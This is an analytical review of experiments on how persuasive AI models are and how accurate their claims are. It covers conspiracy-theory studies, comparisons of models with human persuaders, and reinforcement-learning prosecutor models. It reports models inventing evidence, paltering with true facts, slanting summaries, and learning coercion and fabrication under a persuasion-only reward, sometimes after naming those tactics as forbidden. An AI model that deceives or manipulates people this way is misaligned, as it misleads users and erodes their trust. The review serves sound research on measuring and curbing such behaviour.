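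Costello and colleagues recruited a separate sample for each study, so participants were not randomly assigned to the truthful model or the one permitted to lie. Participants averaged 59 years old in Studies 1 and 2 and 48 in Study 3. Age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed, but the samples may have differed in other ways. If the people in Study 3 had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should have lost about as much of its effect as arguing for a theory did. But the loss was 5.4 points larger when the model argued for a theory, with a margin of error of a little over 4 points.

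If people become more doubtful simply by thinking about a theory again, this drift adds to the measured effect of arguing against the theory and subtracts from the measured effect of arguing for it. The drift therefore does not cancel when the two sides are compared. It does cancel when two instructions on the same side are compared, provided it was the same in each study.

The accuracy results are also exploratory. Costello and colleagues preregistered their analyses for Studies 1, 2 and 4 but not separately for Study 3, though they chose the truth instruction before collecting its data. The January version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), described all three of its experiments as preregistered.

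### Refusals and weaker arguments

A model that declines to argue for a false theory makes few false claims and persuades few people of the theory. On the plot, it looks like a model that argued accurately but unpersuasively, even though it never argued for its assigned position. A truth requirement can therefore lower the average effect in two ways, by weakening the model's arguments or by making it abandon its position.

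To separate the two, Costello and colleagues used the method of *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which distinguishes attempts to persuade from refusals and from replies that make no attempt. In Study 3, the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. If x is the average change in the remaining conversations, then

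0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

and x is about 7.8 points. This agrees with the paper's own estimate that the truthful model kept 64 percent of the standard model's effect when it did argue for the theory. Of the total loss of 7.35 points, about 4.1 came from weaker arguments and 3.3 from conversations in which the model did not argue its side. Costello and colleagues put the loss down largely to the model's failure to comply, but by this calculation weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

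Even the 64 percent may be too high. The model was probably least willing to argue for theories with the least true evidence behind them, so excluding those conversations leaves the theories that are easiest to defend truthfully. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the remaining conversations only with debunking conversations in which the model would have been willing to argue for the theory. Arguing for a theory still moved belief by 3.1 points less than arguing against one, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.06 to 6.12).

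The method also covers only the model's first substantive reply, and a model may concede later. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that only about a fifth of concessions came in the model's first message. In its four experiments, chatbots argued for right or wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability, and were explicitly allowed to say false things. The models conceded in 8.0 percent of conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one.

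Concessions like these can make truth look more persuasive than it is. Among participants who initially disagreed, models that kept to their side persuaded 71 percent, and models that conceded persuaded 8 percent. Models defending wrong answers to such participants conceded 11 percent of the time, which could lower their success rate by up to 7 percentage points. But concessions can't fully explain every advantage of truth. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 never conceded and still succeeded more often with right answers (78 percent) than with wrong ones (63 percent), though that gap could be due to chance.

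Whether to include refusals in the average depends on the question. Refusals matter to someone choosing a model to spread a conspiracy theory. To test whether true claims can persuade as well as false ones, researchers need conversations in which the model argued its side, ideally on topics where it never refuses.

### Four newer models

Study 4 tested four of the strongest models available at the time, with their normal safeguards in place and with permission to invent evidence. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 1,272 participants to a model as well as to a side, which makes the comparison between models cleaner than the one between Studies 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for a theory. False claims are again those that scored below 40.

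| Model | Argued for the theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) |

Claude's claims were about half as likely to be false as Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude moved beliefs at least as far. It moved them 7.1 points more than Gemini did, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and 2.3 points more than Grok did, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that more lying makes a model more persuasive, although the models also differ in skill and style. It doesn't show how persuasive Claude would have been without any false claims, because Study 4 didn't require models to tell the truth.

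GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6 percent. People's views also moved against the theory, so the model's position on the plot, with very accurate claims and a negative effect, is not evidence that accurate claims fail to persuade.

Refusals distorted another outcome even more. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Across all conversations, the shift in what people would post was about 28 times as large when the model was assigned to argue against a theory as when it was assigned to argue for one. Across only the conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, the ratio was about three.

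### Misleading with true statements

The truthful GPT-4o still persuaded some people of conspiracy theories, and most of its claims were accurate. Costello and colleagues think their chatbots made literally true statements that were meant to mislead, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls paltering.

The most accurate conversations support this reading. When the chatbots argued for a theory, belief rose about as much in the most accurate quarter of conversations as it did on average across all conversations in the same study. Within a study, then, greater accuracy came with little or no loss of persuasion. The accurate conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them, since the studies did not control for this difference between topics. But the result also raises the possibility that the truth instruction did more than make claims more accurate. For example, it may have led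 the model to add caveats, which would weaken the argument without changing the accuracy of any claim.

Claim-by-claim checking misses paltering because the average score doesn't depend on the order of the claims or on which facts are left out. If there are three true points in favour of a product and three against it, a summary that lists all six scores 100, and so does one that lists only the three in favour.

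Models can slant a summary while keeping nearly all the facts, as Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) showed in *JANUS*. They gave 12 models and model settings a fixed set of six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, in each of 160 invented scenarios. One prompt asked for a neutral summary. The other gave the model a role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, without asking it to deceive. When given a goal, the models still included about 99 percent of the favourable facts and 98.5 percent of the unfavourable ones, but they put favourable facts earlier and described the facts in more flattering terms.

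In one scenario, a family was considering a health insurance plan that capped the family's own costs at $8,900 a year. The neutral summary called this limit high, while the summary written to increase enrolment called it "just $8,900". The plan covered care outside its network only in listed emergencies, which the second summary presented as an "emergency safety net". A checker comparing the numbers with the source would find nothing wrong, though it might catch that summary's unsupported claim that the network restriction kept premiums low.

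Giannouris and colleagues also asked two people to compare summaries without knowing which prompt had produced them. In 56 percent of judgments on the pairs with the largest measured distortion, they picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the facts justified, compared with 14 percent for the pairs with the smallest. This is good evidence that the measure picks up something readers notice, but the experiment didn't test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision.

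A better fact-checker would not solve the problem if it still rated each claim separately. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats a text as misleading when readers infer more from it than its claims support. It also found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a text into separate claims preserves its truth. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, found that adding the missing background or conditions often prevented a wrong inference. Persuasion researchers could similarly show participants the facts that a chatbot left out and measure how much of its persuasive effect disappears.

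Having people label misleading statements directly is less promising. Jones and colleagues tried this with two coders, who agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category (a kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Misleading statements predicted that the persuader would succeed, but only 1.4 percent of all conversations contained a misleading statement and no false one. These persuaders were allowed to lie, so they had much less reason to mislead with true statements than a model required to tell the truth would have.

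### What the audience ends up believing

Another way to measure accuracy is to check whether the audience ends up with the right answer, regardless of what the persuader claims. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, misleading wordings and forecasts of events such as stock prices. Some participants answered alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the participant toward the right answer or the wrong one. Claude's prompt allowed it to lie.

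| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, people answering alone got 75.3 percent right. Accuracy rose to 83.6 percent when the model argued for the right answer and fell to 57.8 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

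Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when it deceived them and raised it by 12.2 points when it advised them honestly. But most answers would have been right without Claude's advice, so deception had more answers to change. On balance, Claude corrected 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled 22 percent of those that would have been right. This difference may only reflect how firmly people held their answers, rather than an advantage for truth. Someone who answers wrongly in a two-option quiz is often guessing, while many right answers come from people who know. If everyone who didn't know had guessed at random, about 30 percent of all answers would have been lucky guesses. Claude could have produced its whole deceptive effect by spoiling half of these, without changing the mind of anyone who knew the answer.

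Audience accuracy can be measured without a fact-checker. It also captures paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because a misled listener still gives the wrong answer. It also shows whether a persuader makes its audience less accurate overall. On these figures, Claude would have to argue for the right answer about 55 percent of the time for its audience to be as accurate as people who answered alone.

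But audience accuracy can't simply replace claim accuracy on the vertical axis. On questions with a settled answer, it largely restates the persuasion effect, because a more persuasive model raises audience accuracy when it argues for the right answer and lowers it when it argues for the wrong one. Audience accuracy also doesn't penalize false arguments for a true conclusion. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5, when arguing for the right answer to a question about how smooth the Earth would be at the size of a billiard ball, repeatedly exaggerated the height of Mount Everest, in one case nearly fourfold. Most political issues also have no correct final opinion to score.

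The quiz also revealed a drawback of lying that would not show up in a single conversation. With each further question, participants' compliance with Claude's wrong suggestions fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while their compliance with its right suggestions did not detectably fall. After Claude had tried and failed to shake their confidence in a right answer, they followed its later advice, good or bad, 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise.

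Whether people learn to discount a dishonest persuader depends on whether they find out that it misled them. When Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row won them over on the next question 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48 percent for the assistant that had been wrong and 38 percent for the one that had been right, a difference that could be due to chance. A persuader that talks to the same people repeatedly may therefore lose influence through its falsehoods mainly where they can check the answers.

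## Experiments comparing newer models and human persuaders

The frontier estimated from the UK experiment includes no human persuaders and no model newer than spring 2025. Two later projects add both. In every experiment on opinions, their AI persuaders used the information strategy that had worked best in 2025, so differences between models come from the models, not the prompt.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

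*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the three experiments on opinions, each participant discussed one of ten British policy positions with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which it was. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

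All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue and were paid for about eight hours of research. For a second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed how much each of their conversations had changed opinions and what the AI would have written in their place.

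| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Persuasion effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 (3.3–6.1) | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 (5.4–8.5) | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | 7.2 (5.8–8.7) | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 (6.8–9.7) | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 (7.7–11.8) | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |

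Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. The most persuasive, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. The lead had shrunk to 1.5 points when participants answered again five to ten months later.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The second study therefore included an AI limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI (2.8 to 5.5) and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Participants rated its arguments as weaker than the unconstrained AI's and said they had learned less from it. Both ratings were about 12 points lower, nearly twice the drop in ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood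 them.

### Claim counts across 13 conditions

The constraint also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, which suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared average persuasion with the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, across 13 conditions. A fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89).

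With only thirteen averages, we can establish that the relation exists but can't estimate its strength precisely. If we treat the conditions as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. Hackenburg and colleagues also report an R² of 0.89 within the human groups alone, but the first two studies had only four such groups, and two of those groups consisted largely of the same debaters. Even if the two variables were unrelated, four independent points would show a correlation at least this strong about 6 percent of the time. We also can't infer much about individuals from an R² between averages, because averaging removes most of the reasons why one participant changes their mind and another doesn't.

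The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters is awkward for an explanation based on claims alone. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. The constrained AI made 12. Between the constrained and unconstrained AI, each unit on the logarithmic scale went with

4.2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 3.7 points of persuasion

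At that rate, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. The experiment instead measured a tie, with an interval that falls well short of 3.6. The debaters must have persuaded in some way that the number of claims doesn't capture, perhaps by choosing arguments that fitted what the participant had just written.

Hackenburg and colleagues found weak evidence of the same thing when they adjusted for claim counts. At equal counts, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI (−0.1 to 3.0). Without the constrained AI, the difference was −0.9 points (−3.0 to 1.1), meaning humans were less persuasive. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the second depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve because the remaining AI claim counts are far from the human ones.

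The comparison with the constrained AI is still better evidence than the correlation, because participants were assigned at random. It shows that speed and length together add about 4 points to an AI's persuasive effect, but not how much of that comes from claims, since longer messages also leave room for explanation and for answering objections.

### Do inaccurate claims persuade too?

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims did. If only true claims persuaded people, it would have predicted persuasion better.

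The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 could be due to chance, depending on how strongly the two counts correlate with each other. Under Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, the gap is statistically significant with 13 conditions only if the counts correlate above about 0.94. A correlation that high is plausible because the accurate claims are part of the total, but at 0.90 the gap would fall well short of statistical significance.

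Fact-checking errors would also lower the R² for accurate claims, because that count depends on the checker's ratings and the total does not. If the true number of accurate claims predicted persuasion exactly as well as the total, random error making up 16 percent of the variance in the measured counts would reduce the R² from 0.89 to 0.75. If accurate claims were also counted on a logarithmic scale, the checker would typically have to misstate a condition's count by a factor of around 1.5 to produce that much error. The checker's apparent drift during the UK experiment, about 10 points of accuracy, would change a count by a factor of only about 1.15. Checker error is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation unless it differed between persuaders by far more than that.

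Hackenburg and colleagues also compared accurate and inaccurate claims directly and found that both were about equally associated with persuasion. This conflicts with the 2025 results, in which an additional inaccurate claim was associated with almost no change in opinion. False claims may have looked useless in 2025 because the least accurate models argued poorly. They may have looked as effective as true claims in 2026 because the checker wrongly counted some true claims as inaccurate.

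But participants' own ratings support the newer result, because they suggest that people couldn't tell inaccurate claims from accurate ones and so had no reason to discount them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Noise in both measures must have weakened this correlation, but if each had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected figure would still be just 0.10. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

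This would not by itself create a trade-off. Suppose that persuasion depends only on the number of claims, so that P = f(N), where f rises with N. Let N(a) be the largest number of claims per conversation that any achievable persuader can make with accuracy of at least a. The true frontier is then

M(a) = f(N(a))

and it slopes down only where a stricter accuracy requirement reduces the supply of claims. A model that can replace each false claim with a true one loses nothing.

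A model might lose little persuasiveness even if it had to delete its false claims without replacing them. Under the logarithmic relation above, removing 10 percent of its claims would reduce persuasion by about 0.4 points, and removing 40 percent would reduce it by about 1.9. These figures are rough because the slope comes from one contrast in which the length and speed of the messages also changed. They also depend on the assumption that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

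### Human persuaders as comparison points

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistently persuasive model in the 2026 comparison. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) ranked it and Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also described Opus 4.6 as their best performer and chose it for their fundraising experiment.

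Their article describes accuracy only in general terms, without a figure for each persuader. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. A frontier plot would need to show whether the most persuasive model was also accurate, and this description is too general to determine that. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues can't determine it either, because Claude Opus 4.6 argued for mostly false theories in them and was allowed to invent evidence.

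If a model were more accurate than the human groups and had the AI's average lead in persuasion reported in the general description, it would dominate all of them on the plot. Professional debaters and canvassers would then lie inside the estimated frontier, and someone choosing between them and that model would face no trade-off. Compared with models less accurate than they are, people would be more accurate but less persuasive.

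An AI can have a higher share of accurate claims than human persuaders and still tell listeners more false ones, because it makes more claims. A debater who makes 3 claims can make at most 3 false ones. An AI that makes 37 claims needs an accuracy of about 92 percent to stay within that maximum. If the debater gets two of the three claims right, the AI needs about 97 percent accuracy to make no more than 1 false claim.

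Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion's effect on public knowledge depends on what it replaces, since much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. Their human groups provide only a partial comparison with that advocacy, because the persuaders wrote every message during the conversation and could not copy and paste. A campaign's prepared leaflet might contain more claims than a debater can type in 95 seconds, and the claims might be more carefully checked.

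### GPT-5.6 with the 2025 prompt

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in conversations with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. They used the information prompt and fact-checking procedure from the 2025 experiment.

The checker counted 12,681 claims and rated 95.7 percent of them above 50, with a mean score of 90.3. Averaging the shares from each conversation instead, as in 2025, gives 96.2 percent. In three-quarters of the conversations that contained claims, every claim scored above 50. The model declined to persuade in only five conversations, so it did not reach this accuracy by avoiding its task. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had already reworded one position on a flat tax that the model had often refused to defend in testing.

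More than half of the rejected claims, 284 of 545, scored exactly 50, apparently because the checker found no clear evidence either way. It rated only about 2 percent of all claims as more false than true. Undecided claims may have lowered the 2025 scores in the same way.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that GPT-5.6 made 2.0 claims per message, almost three times the 2025 average of 0.7, and suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy. But the 2025 average covers all eight prompts and includes some very small models. The table compares GPT-5.6 with three 2025 models that had the same prompt, using only the GPT-5.6 results from participants who saw no disclosure. Claims per message for the 2025 models are estimates based on that experiment's average of seven messages per conversation.

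| Model with the information prompt | Claims per conversation | Claims per message | Claim accuracy (%) | Claims rated inaccurate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 4.0 | 62.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 3.2 | 72.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 84.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 2.0 | 96.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-5.6 made fewer claims per conversation than any of them, partly because its conversations could last only six turns instead of ten. The March version of GPT-4o made about twice as many claims per message as GPT-5.6. If models become inaccurate because they run out of reliable facts, GPT-5.6 may never have come close to running out. Its accuracy at 28 claims per conversation is unknown. The fairest comparison is with the August version of GPT-4o, which made slightly fewer claims per message than GPT-5.6. The checker rejected about four times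 as large a share of that version's claims.

Some of that difference could come from the checking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their checks on 1 August 2026 and caution that the evidence available online had changed since spring 2025. In the UK experiment, the share of claims rated inaccurate fell by about four-tenths from one study to the next, probably because the checker had become more lenient. Going from the August GPT-4o's 15.6 percent to GPT-5.6's 3.7 percent would take nearly three falls of that size, and going from the March version's 37.9 percent would take more than four. A change in the checker could therefore explain a good part of the first gap, but it is an implausible explanation for the second.

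The persuasion scores are harder to compare, because GPT-5.6's 12.6 points are a before-to-after change on issues that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose for their persuadability. Taken at face value, GPT-5.6 is more persuasive and more accurate than the August GPT-4o, whose persuasion effect with this prompt was 10.4 points. The 2.2-point difference would disappear if drift and the choice of issues had added that much to GPT-5.6's score. GPT-5.6 scored lower on persuasion than GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o, which both moved opinion by more than 15 points, although shorter conversations may have reduced its score. It extends the estimated frontier towards higher accuracy but leaves its most persuasive end unchanged.

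### When people know the chatbot's aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned participants to three groups, all of which talked to the same chatbot. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third group also saw a card and a banner, but their card added the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

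| What participants saw | Opinion change, before to after | Claims per conversation | Claim accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 | 8.0 | 96.3 |
| AI label | 13.1 | 8.4 | 95.6 |
| AI label and persuasive aim | 6.3 | 8.9 | 95.2 |

The label alone made no detectable difference (0.1 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1). About 98 percent of the people who saw no label also said they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave people little new information. The result can't show what would happen if people who believed they were talking to a person learned otherwise, as some participants in the comparison with human persuaders might have.

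Disclosing the aim reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (4.4 to 9.2). Participants who saw the disclosure exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot and so read slightly more claims, of about the same accuracy, but were half as persuaded. They also reported arguing back more in their heads, and 15.5 percent openly disagreed in the chat, compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no disclosure. The number of claims may predict which persuader does best with an unsuspecting audience, but it does not determine how much those claims persuade people.

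A law could therefore shift a model's position on the horizontal axis without any change to the model. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires chatbots to be identified as AI, but that kind of disclosure had no measurable effect in this experiment. A rule that also required disclosure of aims might halve the persuasion effects of all conditions, leaving their order unchanged, or it might reduce some effects more than others. For example, people may be less wary after reading a card that quotes an instruction to present evidence than after reading one that quotes an instruction to make evidence up. In that case, the dishonest persuader would lose more of its effect, and part of the trade-off would disappear. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one prompt, so their experiment cannot show which of these would happen.

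## Training experiments with simulated audiences

Each measurement in the experiments so far typically required conversations with hundreds of people, so it is expensive to follow a model through its training. Researchers can avoid this cost by having a second language model play the audience. They can then test the same persuader at many stages of training, and study tactics such as threats without using them on people. They can also restrict the persuader to a fixed list of facts. A checker can then find invented claims by comparing the persuader's claims with the list, which is easier than searching the web for a little-known statistic.

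Wei and colleagues used this approach to find out what a model learns when training rewards only persuasion, and how much less persuasive it becomes when training also penalises bad tactics.

### A prosecutor model and a juror model

Wei and colleagues' material comes from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. For *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each transcript into a list of evidence, usually with 8 to 25 items. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 trials and kept another 100 for testing.

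In each trial, a small model acts as the prosecutor and tries to convince a larger one, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor sees the whole evidence list, but the juror sees only a summary of the charge and what the prosecutor writes. Nobody speaks for the defence. After each of three turns, the juror states the probability of guilt from 0 to 1. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is told to change its mind reluctantly. The belief shift is the juror's final probability minus its starting one, so a shift of 0.10 corresponds to 10 points on the opinion scale used with people.

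The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task several times and is then updated to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward came from the juror's stated beliefs, whereas the UK experiment used a reward model trained on conversations with people.

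After 100 training steps with a reward for belief change alone, both models shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.86, up from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, even though the prompt included an instruction to be honest. By the end, Qwen3-4B fabricated something in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror and in 73 percent of trials with the neutral one. In one trial it cited a surveillance video from a pub, although the court's records end in 1913.

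The trained models also made things up more than before when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, though neither task was part of the training. Qwen3-8B's count of inventions more than doubled.

The prosecutor may have invented some claims because it had too little material. The prompt called for about 500 words per turn, or 1,500 in all. The listed items averaged about 33 words, so even 25 of them come to little more than 800 words, and the prosecutor had to fill the rest with argument, repetition or invention. But the untrained models had to write the same amount and invented only about one claim, so most of the increase must come from the reward.

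To see which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 conversations and adjusted for differences between prompts, models and cases. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and dictating the juror's conclusion were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger belief shifts. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward gave the prosecutor no incentive to choose honest tactics over dishonest ones.

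The models playing prosecutor sometimes failed to identify their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from several stages of training and asked the models, with the evidence list in view, whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Claims from later stages were easier to identify as false, but later versions of the models were worse at identifying the same claims. They did worst when asked in the middle of the trial. An answer given while playing prosecutor could itself be a lie, so errors made outside the trial are better evidence that some fabrications were honest mistakes.

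### How the frontier plot is built

The full reward, including the penalty for bad tactics, is

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f − λ Σₖ xₖ

Here μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's belief before the trial and after the third turn, and f is a score for writing in the required format. There are 11 misaligned tactics, and xₖ is 1 if a judge model finds tactic k anywhere in the prosecutor's arguments. The penalty λ was either 0 or 0.3. At 0.3, using a misaligned tactic increases the reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3, which is a third of the largest possible increase for the stubborn juror (0.9).

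Each point on the plot is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The horizontal axis shows its belief shift against the stubborn juror, and the vertical axis shows the average number of different misaligned tactics it used per trial. The best checkpoints combine a large shift with few tactics. Wei and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint five times on the 100 test trials.

They compared three families of methods. The first gives the prosecutor guidance, a prompt that defines 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics. Sometimes the prosecutor is first trained on 614 clean demonstrations, which are trials argued without any forbidden tactic by either the same small model or GPT-5.4-mini. The second family adds the penalty. The third trains the prosecutor to recognise fabricated claims while still rewarding only belief change. The table gives each reported change for Qwen3-4B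 first, then for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Change in belief shift | Change in misaligned tactics per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief change only, 100 steps | +76%, +132% | More than +25% for both |
| Guidance, before reinforcement learning | Not stated | −6.2%, −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | Not stated | −19.2%, −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | Not stated | −45.1%, −16.4% |
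| Guidance and penalty, 200 steps | +27.3%, +26.0% | −56.7%, −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty, 200 steps | +31.0%, +48.5% | −72.1%, −60.5% |
| Training to recognise fabrication, with a reward for belief change only | Not stated | Almost the same as with the belief reward alone |

The baseline for the two penalty rows is not spelled out, but the natural reading is each run's own starting point.

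Guidance and demonstrations helped at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once training rewarded belief change alone. The model sometimes correctly identified forbidden tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. Training it to recognise fabrication produced nearly perfect accuracy on that task but left its behaviour almost unchanged, so recognising falsehoods better was not enough to make these persuaders accurate.

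The penalty changed the models' behaviour but left them less persuasive than belief-only training did. If the guided models started near the same belief shifts as the unguided ones (0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B), the penalised models ended near 0.62 and 0.47, well short of the 0.86 reached with belief-only training. Qwen3-4B kept about a third of the gain from that training, and Qwen3-8B about a fifth.

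Wei and colleagues attribute the small gains to limited exploration, meaning that the models seldom found effective permitted tactics. Their results support this, because small models that started from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations reached a better trade-off with the same penalty and did about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The earlier penalised models had therefore not reached a limit, so their small gains do not establish how persuasive an honest prosecutor could be.

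The plot also shows changes over training time in finer detail than it shows the trade-off. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may fall inside the frontier only because its training is unfinished. Training models with a series of penalties between 0 and 0.3, each until its scores stopped changing, would show how much persuasiveness is lost with each reduction in bad tactics.

### What the vertical axis leaves out

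The vertical axis does not measure claim accuracy, because only four of the 11 misaligned tactics distort facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are forms of coercion, such as threats, posing as an official or telling the juror what probability to state, and a prosecutor can use all of them without making a false claim about the evidence.

Each tactic also counts only once per trial. A prosecutor who invents six pieces of evidence but does nothing else wrong scores 1, while one who sticks to the record but makes a threat and discourages the juror from disagreeing scores 2, so the less accurate prosecutor looks better. For the same reason, the penalty does not discourage a model that has already invented one witness from inventing five more.

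The penalty cut misaligned tactics by 55 to 72 percent, but this probably overstates the improvement in accuracy, because most of the reduction came from coercive tactics. Distortive tactics were harder to remove. A plot of fabricated claims per trial, which Wei and colleagues counted for the belief-only runs, would come closer to showing the frontier between persuasion and accuracy.

Even that count would measure whether claims match Gemini's list, not whether they are true. In January 1800, the Old Bailey tried George Gowens for robbing Ann Griffiths of a banknote, and the jury acquitted him. A prosecutor could repeat her accusation without adding to the count, even if it was false, but any true detail that Gemini left out would be counted as a fabrication.

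Cheng and colleagues had 35 crowdworkers check the annotations for 435 pieces of evidence. The workers adjusted 229 of them and rated the overall quality at 4.63 out of 7. They checked how strongly each item pointed to guilt and how the items were connected, but not whether the lists were complete.

The scoring does not penalize the prosecutor for using true evidence selectively. It permits framing, appeals to fear or guilt, and presenting facts that confirm existing beliefs. A prosecutor who mentions only the incriminating evidence can therefore score zero. Like claim-by-claim fact-checking, the scoring does not detect paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

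### One model as juror, judge and source of the penalty

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B plays the juror and also judges which tactics the prosecutor used, so its errors can affect both axes at once. The risk is smaller for fabrication, because only the judge sees the evidence list. For coercion, both roles rely on the same text. If the model fails to detect some kind of pressure, it may yield to it as the juror and overlook it as the judge, and the prosecutor will appear both persuasive and non-coercive.

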